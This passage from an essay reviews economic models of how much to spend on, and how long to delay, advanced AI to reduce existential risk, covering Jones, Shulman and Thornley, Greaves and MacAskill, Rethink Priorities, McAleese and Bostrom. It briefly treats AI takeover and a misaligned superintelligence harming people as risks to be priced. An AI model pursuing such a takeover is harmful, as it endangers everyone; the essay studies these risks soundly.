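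With the full cost included, the best amount to spend depends on when the risk falls. If half the risk is reducible and a 5% risk all falls within the coming decade, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year. If the same 5% is spread over a century, the best amount for this decade is zero.

The survey also covered a broader outcome than Jones's model, which counts only deaths as losses. An AI takeover that left everyone alive would not count as a loss in the model. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, similarly asks how the model would treat disasters that don't end in death, such as a concentration of economic and political power.

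Even a survey with the right outcome and horizon might not give δ0, because the answers probably already assume some precautions. If a researcher answers 1% because they expect precautions to halve the risk, δ0 is 2%. The best amount to spend would then be higher, but it would have to cover the expected precautions as well as any new ones.

Jones offers no evidence for φ or ξ. The closest elicited figures for the reducible share are the 28% and 60% implied by Clarke and colleagues' survey, but those describe the expected work of particular communities, not unlimited spending. No survey has asked about anything like ξ, and respondents would struggle to estimate it because nobody has seen a country spend a year's GDP on one research problem.

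Jones also assumes that each additional year's worth of GDP spent removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible risk, so the first billion dollars reduces risk hardly any more than the hundredth. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. In Jones's central case, ten years of spending at $100 million a year would remove about one part in 45,000 of the reducible risk. If safety researchers have achieved more than that, as seems likely, then either ξ is too low or early spending is much more effective than the equation implies.

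The curve also never rises, so in the equation extra spending can be wasted but can't increase risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), who had not read the paper, observed that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse each other of increasing it. For example, safety research that made AI systems more useful could speed up a race.

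### The case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley make a different argument from Jones's but reach a similar conclusion, that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it gives no weight to future generations. Their proposed measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

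They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume that their measures would reduce its probability over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. With a world population of just under 9 billion, an American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
2. A reduction of 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
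3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think the measures would more likely reduce risk by 0.5 percentage points than by their cautious estimate of 0.1. Their baseline for the three dangers together is 1.85% per decade, so a 0.1-point reduction would remove about 5% of the risk and a 0.5-point reduction about 27%. They defend the cautious figure by asking readers to picture many possible versions of the world that fit the evidence. They say the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains their judgement clearly but doesn't provide evidence for it.

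Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's central case, $400 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.45 basis points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure is 10 basis points, over twenty times as much. The gap may be partly because they cover three dangers and chose specific measures, such as disease surveillance, whose benefits are easier to see. The gap explains why their plan passes a cost-benefit test that Jones's central case fails when its full cost is included.

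At their lowest prices, an AI budget of $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the probability of a global catastrophe by only about 0.15 basis points, or roughly one part in 700 of the AI risk in their baseline. Someone could therefore support a budget of that size even if they thought safety research was mostly ineffective.

The baseline is weaker. For AI, they spread Ord's 10% evenly over ten decades and assume that any such catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period may come after this decade. Ord's figure also includes takeovers that leave people alive, and it may already account for some of these measures. Halving the AI risk in the baseline for these reasons would double the fraction that the $10 billion had to remove, to about one part in 350, which is still very small.

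### Who would pay

Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives, so the United States could justify the $400 billion on its own. They point out that a $1 trillion programme with the same 0.1-point effect would fail the test for one country but could be worthwhile for several countries sharing the cost.

Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, considers this a serious gap. When people stayed at home during the pandemic, they mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, so other countries have a reason to let it pay. If that country restrained its own AI industry, some others might even speed up theirs.

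Chevalier also doubts that governments value preventing extinction as highly as Jones supposes. She roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence to reduce the chance of an asteroid killing its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. At that value, even Jones's original formula, which leaves out most of the cost, gives zero spending in the central case.

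This is good evidence of what governments do, but weaker evidence of what people want. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Voters may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster, and even harder for AI, because experts disagree about the probability itself. Some people may also think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, while longtermists think it is much worse.

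Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting and preventing it, close to the 1% that Jones says is the least he can justify for AI. This at least shows that a country can sustain spending on that scale for a danger it shares with others.

He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI. Some of Jones's 15.8% might therefore be income that people give up because AI progresses more slowly, rather than money paid to researchers. That would make the sum easier to imagine, but ξ would then have to describe the effects of both a slowdown and research.

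Lashkari suggests that a cautious government might plan for the worst plausible probabilities instead of average ones. Under this approach, a government that is unsure how large the risk is should spend more. But if it is unsure whether spending works, it should save its money, because in the worst case spending achieves nothing.

### Other models

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), ask how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for its benefits. In their central estimate, even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, society should build it only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. Jones's central case leaves a residual risk of 0.67% after ten years of enormous spending, which is too high to justify building the AI by Growiec and Prettner's standard.

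In Jones's earlier work, such limits depend heavily on assumptions about people's preferences. According to his slides, people who aren't very averse to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction for growth of 10% a year. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, but some of them would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates from disease.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also questions the baseline, objecting that research like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people without considering what incentives it would have to help them or leave them alone. If those incentives were strong, δ0 would be lower. They could also change φ, since measures that made cooperation more attractive to the system might be among the best ways to reduce the risk.

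In Jones's model, spending has the same effect whether it comes at the start or the end of the decade. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, drops that assumption. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power between improving its systems (50%), serving customers (45%) and safety research (5%). Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers risk from then on, so earlier research reduces risk for longer.

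Gan calculates what would happen if the company moved computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on. This would reduce the services customers receive during an 18-month surge in AI capability by 11.5%. An assumed 75% probability of catastrophe would fall to 51%, and an assumed 25% probability would fall to 14%.

The reducible share is 32% in the first case and 44% in the second, although the same policy cuts the *cumulative hazard*, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by about half in both. When the danger is high, a world that escapes one catastrophe is more likely to suffer another later, so halving the hazard prevents a smaller fraction of catastrophes. Jones uses the same φ for every baseline, but if Gan is right about how the danger builds up, φ should be lower when δ0 is 50% than when it is 1%.

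## What an extra billion dollars or an extra researcher changes

Jones's budgets run to trillions of dollars, but a foundation might have a billion to give away, and a graduate choosing a career can contribute only their own work. They need to know the marginal reduction, meaning how much their own contribution would lower the risk, and this can be tiny even when most of the risk is avoidable. For example, if a trillion dollars would remove half of a 10% risk (invented figures), that is 5 percentage points, or 500 basis points, so the average billion removes half a basis point.

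### Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars

Two philosophers, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. One of their examples is spending on AI safety. The calculation has four steps:

1. Surveys of AI researchers and of people at a conference on global catastrophes both gave a median of 5% for an existential catastrophe from AI.
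2. To be very conservative, Greaves and MacAskill lower this to 0.1% over the coming century.
3. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.
4. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives 0.001%, which is a tenth of a basis point, or 10 microdooms.

Only the 5% comes from a survey. The 0.1% is a deliberately low version of that figure, and the 1% is an assumption. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

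Despite its low baseline, the calculation could overstate the reduction, because the 1% of the risk that a billion dollars is assumed to remove could be far too high. If the baseline were 5% but a billion dollars removed only one ten-thousandth of it, the reduction would be 0.05 basis points, half of what they present as a minimum. Their own pandemic example gives reason to doubt the 1%. It uses an estimate that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by at least 1%, which is 250 times the cost they assume for the same share of AI risk. They call the pandemic figure very conservative, and money may well have gone further in AI safety in 2020, when the only major foundation focusing on it spent less than $30 million a year. But at the pandemic price, a billion dollars would reduce AI risk by only 0.0004 basis points from their original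 baseline.

Their conclusion can hold despite errors of this size because they count future people. Even on their lowest estimate of how many people will ever live, 100 trillion, each $100 spent on AI safety is worth 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. If the 1% were a thousand times too high, AI safety would still save more lives per dollar. For a donor who counts only people alive today, a much smaller error could reverse the conclusion.

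### One more researcher

Other estimates count people instead of dollars. A simple model posted on an online forum assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, and that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody. It also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce averts roughly the same additional amount. This formula reproduces its result:

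reduction from *n* people = 20% × ln(1 + *n*) / ln(1 + 100,000)

By this formula, the 351st researcher averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point of risk. The first 350 avert 10.2 percentage points in total, an average of 291 microdooms each, so the 351st contributes about a sixth as much as the average researcher before them.

The same post gives estimates under two other assumptions. If risk falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the workforce grows from 350 to 10,000, each new person averts about 10 microdooms. If the current 350 people already avert 10 points, and a tenth of them account for nine tenths of the effect, the mean is 286 microdooms per person but the median is 31. The mean is 10 points divided by 350 people, so it doesn't indicate how much a newcomer would add.

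The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has modelled programmes that bring people into the field. It estimates that a prize competition produces about 390 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars, a workshop 3,300, and a social event at a machine learning conference 29,000. The social event cost $5,200 and, according to the model, produced 150 quality-adjusted research years.

Converting these figures into risk reduction requires an assumption about how much risk a research year averts. If a ten-year career averts 49 microdooms, each research year averts about 5. The prize competition would then avert 19.5 basis points per million dollars, and a billion dollars spent at that rate would avert 195 percentage points, which is impossible. At the social event's rate, a single million would avert 14.5 percentage points. Either a research year averts far less than 5 microdooms or these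 opportunities run out quickly, since there are limited numbers of conferences and of researchers to meet at them. The centre's models are better suited to comparing small programmes with each other, but even then the inputs are weak. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of them as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency.

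### Basis points per billion dollars

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities described twelve ways that a $100 million project to reduce existential risk might turn out and judged how plausible each was, rather than defending one estimate. The scenarios cover all causes of existential risk over the next 120 to 180 years.

To put the forum model in the same unit, suppose a ten-year research career costs $2 million, so a billion dollars pays for 500 careers. The $2 million figure is invented, and doubling it would roughly halve the results.

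| Estimate | Baseline risk | Basis points averted per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | 0.1%, assumed | 0.1 |
| The same, using the survey median | 5%, elicited | 5 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023: conservative scenarios | All causes | 0.2–0.8 |
| Rethink Priorities: less conservative scenarios | All causes | 1.5–7.2 |
| Rethink Priorities: implausible scenarios | All causes | 55–567 |
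| Forum model, straight line | Above 20%, assumed | 52 |
| Forum model, logarithmic | Above 20%, assumed | 154 |

The logarithmic model's figure is about 1,500 times Greaves and MacAskill's, mostly because the baselines differ. A billion dollars removes 1% of the baseline risk in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, at most 2.6% in the straight-line model and at most 7.7% in the logarithmic one. These shares are fairly close, but they are guesses by people sympathetic to the work and don't confirm one another. Jones's response curve implies a share of about 0.001%.

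Rethink Priorities would probably find the forum model's results too optimistic. It considers risk reductions of 50 basis points or more per billion dollars implausible, partly because they exceed even researchers' more optimistic projections.

Averting one basis point of risk this century may also lower humanity's total risk by less than a basis point, because a later catastrophe could still occur. The total falls by 0.9 basis points if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving everything that comes later, but by only 0.1 if that chance is 10%. Estimates of the value of safety work often assume a "time of perils", in which risk is high now and drops to a low level if humanity survives. A Rethink Priorities researcher, replying to a reader when the organization launched a new fund in May 2026, conceded that the future may not follow this pattern.

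### Work that would have happened anyway

Each of these estimates depends on how much work is already under way. In the logarithmic model, the next researcher averts 49 microdooms when the field has 350 people, 25 when it has 700 and 1.7 when it has 10,000. An estimate made for a small field can therefore be badly out of date a few years later, even if views of the risk haven't changed. Greaves and MacAskill say that the neglect of this work is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best projects for the long-term future.

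As the field grows, it also becomes more likely that someone else would have paid for a given project. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains the model behind the 2026 fund, notes that a donation can draw new funders into an area or crowd out existing ones, and that data on what those funders would otherwise have done are scarce. For example, if a project had a 60% chance of finding another funder, a donor who pays for it can claim 40% of its effect outright. In the other 60% of cases, the donation frees up the second funder's money. If that money goes to something half as good, the donor's total contribution is 40% + 60% × 50%, or 70% of the project's effect. If it goes to something with no benefit, the total is only 40%.

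Some estimates make this adjustment explicitly. In a forum discussion about reforming powerful institutions, a reader worked through an estimate in which spending $10 billion over a century would halve the existential risk that comes from the US president's executive office. Assuming that two fifths of the improvement would have happened anyway lowered the estimated reduction from 2.25 to 1.35 basis points per billion dollars, or 0.135 percentage points in total.

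A researcher who takes a post at an AI safety organisation has usually beaten another candidate. If the runner-up would have done the work 80% as well, hiring the better candidate adds only the remaining 20%, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. A new researcher adds much more when organisations can't fill their posts or have the money to hire both candidates.

### When safety work raises the risk

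Except for Rethink Priorities' scenarios, all the estimates so far assume that safety work can fail but can't do harm. That is optimistic, since safety work could speed up a race or reassure people who would otherwise demand stricter rules. In *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, MichaelA (2021) agreed with a reader that basically every intervention has downside risks, because money and knowledge can end up with people who have bad goals, or good goals and bad plans. As far as he knew, nobody had modelled these risks in detail.

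One group's mistake can also damage the work of others. For example, an official who hears a bad proposal from one group may decline to meet the next. Rethink Priorities thinks this risk matters more for AI than for global health, because several AI groups often try to influence policy in the same countries.

In the 2023 scenarios, the expected reduction is roughly

P(any effect) × [P(good) − P(bad) × relative size of the harm] × reduction if the project succeeds

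where P(good) and P(bad) assume that the project has some effect. Two of the scenarios are identical except that the chance of a good effect is 55% in one and 90% in the other. The expected reduction is 0.8 basis points per billion dollars in the first and 1.6 in the second. Making a project less likely to backfire can thus be worth as much as doubling the benefit when it works.

None of the twelve scenarios has a negative expected effect, because the assumptions rule that out. In every scenario, good effects are more likely than bad ones, and the harm is no larger than the benefit would be. With a 70% chance of a good effect, a project does more harm than good on average once the harm exceeds about 2.3 times the benefit. That could happen if, for example, a modest improvement in testing helped a careless company release a dangerous system months earlier.

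A donor who especially wants to avoid making things worse would be even stricter. When Rethink Priorities gave slightly more weight to doing harm or having no effect, every scenario with a 45% chance of backfiring became worse than doing nothing. The scenarios with a 10% chance remained better than doing nothing when this extra weight was small to moderate.

### A 97.3% chance of no effect

Rethink Priorities also released an interactive tool in 2023, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which compares work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each input, and the tool simulates 150,000 possible outcomes. According to a user who tried it, the placeholder values for a very large AI safety project gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. If the project did have an effect, it was good with a probability of 70% and bad with a probability of 30%,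 and the harm was 30% as large as the benefit of a success. On average, then, the project achieves

2.7% × (70% − 30% × 30%) = 1.6%

of what a success would achieve. The chance of backfiring lowers the expected benefit by only about an eighth, whereas the chance of no effect removes 97.3% of it.

The result in basis points depends on what a success would achieve. If it removed a tenth of a 10% risk, which is 100 basis points, the expected reduction would be 1.6 basis points. For a project costing $10 billion, that is 0.16 per billion dollars, close to Greaves and MacAskill's figure. (The 10%, the tenth and the $10 billion are illustrations, not Rethink Priorities' results.)

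The placeholders are questionable. A reader commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement of the tool noticed that the very large project was more likely than a small one to have no effect, and equally likely to backfire if it did have one. The reader expected a large project to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire, which seems more realistic.

The value of such a project is also hard to estimate by simulation. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the expected value was positive in some runs of the tool and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations. The illustration above suggests why. In 150,000 simulated worlds, the project would prevent extinction in about 28 and cause it in about 4. The value of each depends on how long humanity would have lasted and how far it would have spread, so one world with an enormous future can determine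 whether the project's estimated value is positive or negative.

Rethink Priorities' newer model has a similar difficulty. *How the Donor Compass model works*, which uses data from March 2026, describes an imaginary donor who cares about people at all times, including the far future. The donor first takes every simulated outcome at face value, and then discounts the most optimistic ones. Outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile keep their full weight. Above that, the weight drops to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th.

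| Fund | Score with all outcomes at face value | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Discounting only the best outcomes will make any evenly balanced gamble look bad. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $100, a 1% chance of losing $100 and a 98% chance of nothing has an average of zero. Without the win, the average becomes negative, though the most likely outcome is still nothing. So the negative scores don't imply that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, which is how Rethink Priorities interprets them.

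The difference between the two catastrophe funds is more worrying. Discounting the best outcomes lowers the biosecurity fund's score to about zero, but lowers the AI fund's score by more than 25 times its original value. In this model, the expected benefit of AI funding is the small difference between a very large possible gain and a harm nearly as large, so increasing the harm by about 4% would eliminate the benefit. The model runs thousands to millions of simulations for each fund. If its results are as noisy as the 2023 tool's, even the sign of the AI fund's score could be partly due to chance.

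The AI fund also does badly when all outcomes count at face value. With $100 million to spend in steps of $10 million and diminishing returns, the imaginary donor gives $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear safety and nothing to AI. Rethink Priorities' method makes every project less effective as funding grows, but it doesn't distinguish work that becomes less likely to succeed from work that becomes more likely to backfire. Extra money for work that becomes more likely to backfire is not just wasted eventually, but undoes some of the good that earlier money did.

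### Whether invented numbers are better than none

Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting a percentage on extinction risk makes a guess look better founded than it is. The same objection applies to these estimates of how much the risk can be reduced. No experiment supports Greaves and MacAskill's 1%, the forum model's 20 points or the tool's 97.3%. Rethink Priorities itself says its assumptions about how much specific projects can reduce extinction risk are uncertain.

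The reply also applies to donors, because their choices imply a number just as a government's policy does. By Greaves and MacAskill's figure, a billion dollars spent on malaria nets would save 250,000 people. Averting 0.31 basis points of extinction risk would save the same number in expectation, counting only people alive today. A donor who buys nets to save as many people alive today as possible is therefore acting as if a billion dollars of AI safety work would avert less than 0.31 basis points, or about one part in 3,200 of a 10% risk. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 0.1 basis points is below that threshold, and the 5 they would get from the survey median is well above it. Rethink Priorities' 2023 results, which also count the next few generations, imply a threshold of about 0.15 basis points.

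The reply is slightly overstated, because donors can have other reasons for their choices. Someone might prefer bed nets because trials have shown that they work, or because they are very unlikely to do harm, without having any view on how many basis points of risk AI safety work could avert. But a donor who rejects AI safety work because it would achieve too little has made an estimate, even if they haven't written it down.

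In response to the charge that models let people fudge results, Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* claims that informal reasoning makes fudging easier. That is only half right, because a modeller who dislikes an answer can still adjust the inputs until the model gives one they prefer, although readers who can see the inputs may notice.

The model for the 2026 fund cut the effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%, to allow for the ways AI might disrupt it. When a reader asked where the 40% came from, a member of staff said he had informally asked several people, including some at AI companies, and used his own judgement. He also reported that raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI, so that guess mattered little. By contrast, an estimate like Greaves and MacAskill's changes in direct proportion to the guessed share of the risk that a billion dollars removes.

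## Whether delay removes risk or postpones it

An extra billion dollars pays for more safety work, while a delay gives existing researchers more time before anyone builds a dangerous system. More time also helps in Jones's model, because people can spend money on safety for more years. *AI 2040* proposes a slowdown of about ten years. But delay has drawbacks that a research grant doesn't. During a delay, the world still faces engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent, and people keep dying of illness and old age. The best length of delay depends on which of these harms someone counts.

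### McAleese's model

McAleese built his model in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It relies on a distinction between two kinds of danger. A *transition risk* (he also calls it a step risk) comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligent system. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike, adds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. He used four inputs:

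- **AI risk at the start:** 50% if someone had built superintelligence in 2022. This lies between his 90% for a world with no alignment work and Ord's 10%.
- **Safety progress:** alignment research lowers that risk by about 1 percentage point a year, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve.
- **State risks:** about 0.003% a year in total, from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics.
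- **Other new technologies:** about 8% over the century, mostly from engineered pandemics and inventions nobody has foreseen.

The first two are McAleese's guesses, and he derived the others from Ord's judgements.

A year's delay removes about 300 times as much AI risk as it adds in state risk. If the 8% risk from other technologies is spread evenly over the century, it adds roughly 0.08 points a year, still far less than the 1 point of AI risk that a year's delay removes. McAleese doesn't name an ideal delay, but his numbers imply 50 years.

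| Delay | AI risk at launch | Risk from everything else while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 25 years | 25% | 2.1% | 26.6% |
| 50 years | 0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 75 years | 0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

On these assumptions, a 50-year delay would remove 92% of the original risk. Waiting any longer would only add to the other dangers.

The steady decline of 1 point a year is the weakest assumption. In comments on McAleese's forum post, a reviewer doubted that going from 50% to 49% would take as long as going from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that he had expected research to get harder, but thought a growing number of researchers and a clearer view of the final technology would make up for it. He later added a curve with diminishing returns to his graph.

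Diminishing returns make the best delay longer but less effective. Suppose each year of research removes 2% of the remaining AI risk, which is 1 percentage point in the first year and less each year after that. If the other dangers continue at the same rate, the best delay is about 120 years, and the total risk is still about 14%.

The reviewer also questioned the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would reduce all other existential risk to almost nothing. McAleese thought that, by definition, such a system would be both safe and powerful enough to deal with the other threats. Another reader pointed out that governments might go to war against it, and McAleese agreed that the risk of conflict could rise around the time it was created. If an aligned system removed only some of the other dangers, there would be less reason to hurry to build one.

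The model's timetable is out of date. McAleese cited forecasts that put general AI at around 2040, whereas Kokotajlo gives even odds of fully automated AI research by late 2028. If work lowers the risk by 1 percentage point a year, the work done between 2022 and 2028 would reduce it only from 50% to 44%.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

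His simplest version compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a failed launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching gives people more years on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, because people can also wait for the technology to become safer.

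With waiting allowed, his assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and *k* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If each year's work removes 10% of the remaining risk, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this threshold, but not the threshold itself. The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* follow the formula:

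| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety work is slow, and people don't need to wait long when that work is very fast. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress on safety is fairly slow.

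Bostrom then adds other things people care about. The next table assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each later year of life 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
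| People are moderately averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With all of these included, the risk at launch is 17.9% if it starts at 20% and 20.6% if it starts at 50%. The delay that is best for people alive today removes about a tenth of the risk in the first case and 59% in the second.

### When to pause

Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. He expects safety research to speed up once a general AI system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the following year, then returns to 5%. If the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, the same length as the fast period. Safety work during that pause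 removes 48% of the remaining risk, which would take almost 13 years at 5% a year.

If people could also build the system sooner, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards general AI and being ready to slow down just before full deployment. This advice assumes the burst of safety progress and depends on developers stopping when the time comes. He says the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it probably couldn't pause for 1.3 years on its own.

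A fixed pause also makes less sense if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, developers run safety tests and launch when the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%.

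### Lives now or humanity's survival

McAleese and Bostrom would choose very different delays even if they agreed about AI. Suppose, as McAleese did, that the risk is 50% and falls by 1 point a year. Someone who wants to minimise existential risk should wait 50 years. Someone who uses Bostrom's basic model should launch immediately, as a comparison with waiting one year shows:

- Launching now gives each person an average of 700 more years, which is half of 1,400.
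- Waiting a year lowers the risk by 1 point, which is worth 14 years of life per person, and people also get to live through that year.
- But 2.5% of people die while waiting, and they lose an average of 700 years each. Spread over everyone, that is a loss of 17.5 years.

The loss of 17.5 years is larger than the gain of 15.

However, a yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. In a population of more than 8 billion, it would mean over 200 million deaths in the first year, but the current 170,000 deaths a day add up to only about 62 million a year. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and the same risk of dying each year, but real death rates start lower and rise as people age. At a yearly rate of 1%, which is roughly right for the coming decade, the loss from waiting would be 7 years instead of 17.5, and waiting would be better.

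The same change greatly alters the earlier results. With a death rate of 1% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, the risk threshold for launching falls from 18.6% to 8%. The best delay from a starting risk of 20% rises from 8 months to almost nine years. Bostrom does not make this correction, and it weakens his general finding that the best delays are short.

The deeper difference is about what counts as a loss. Bostrom's calculation treats extinction as being as bad as the separate deaths of everyone alive, and doesn't count people who haven't been born. A longtermist would give extinction far more weight. Bostrom doesn't claim that his perspective is the right one overall, only that it may be part of a better view. He leaves the question of how to minimise existential risk for later work.

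Another objection, from a reader of the paper, is that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A second reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. These are good reasons not to set policy by Bostrom's model alone, but the deaths during a delay still matter.

In the basic model in Bostrom's paper, the remaining delay gets shorter as time passes because the risk keeps falling towards a fixed threshold. After one year of a three-year delay, only two years are left. A reader commenting on the paper worried that if a model counts only living people, the best delay would stay the same for each new generation, so nobody would ever launch. That would be a serious problem if safety never improved. Bostrom does think that people might keep putting off a launch for other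 reasons, such as a reluctance to face an immediate danger.

Even people who care mainly about their own survival may want a long delay. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's formula, people with fewer years left should accept more risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 48%, and someone with sixty years left should accept up to 13%. But Haggstrom should still want to wait if he thinks the current risk is well above his own limit.

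### How a delay could backfire

Both models assume that more time makes AI safer. More time helps only if somebody uses it for safety work, and several things could go wrong in the meantime.

**Computing power could build up.** If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people no chance to get used to weaker systems first. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team. Governments could also slow chip production, but he expects this to be difficult because manufacturers have strong reasons to keep improving their products.

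**Less careful developers could catch up.** A pause that binds only some companies or countries could push the work towards secret projects, armies or uncooperative governments. In an invented example, a three-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 14.6%, but a careless rival might take the lead and launch a system with a 40% risk. The pause would raise the overall risk if the chance of being overtaken were above about 21%. A leading company could reduce this danger by pausing only while it stayed ahead. An international agreement with inspections could allow a longer pause, but Bostrom fears that strict worldwide enforcement could become permanent or lead towards totalitarian government.

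**A pause could come too early.** If people saw no benefit from a first pause, they might refuse a second one when it would help more. Ignored warnings could have a similar effect if no disaster followed. Bostrom concedes that even a failed campaign for a pause might lead to more money for safety research.

**Another danger could arrive first.** If a new technology were about to make engineered pandemics much easier to create, people might need aligned AI quickly to defend against them. McAleese considers building AI first for this reason, but notes that hurrying would leave less time to align it. He prefers to slow all dangerous technologies while speeding up safety research and other protective work. This avoids the trade-off but requires even more cooperation than pausing AI alone.

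These problems mean that a delay's effect on risk depends on who pauses, when, and what they do with the time. They don't show that delay is bad in general.

### One dangerous transition or many dangerous centuries

In both models, AI is mainly a transition risk, meaning one that humanity faces once, at launch. A delay that cuts this risk from 20% to 10% is therefore a permanent gain, while a delay that leaves it at 20% only postpones the danger.

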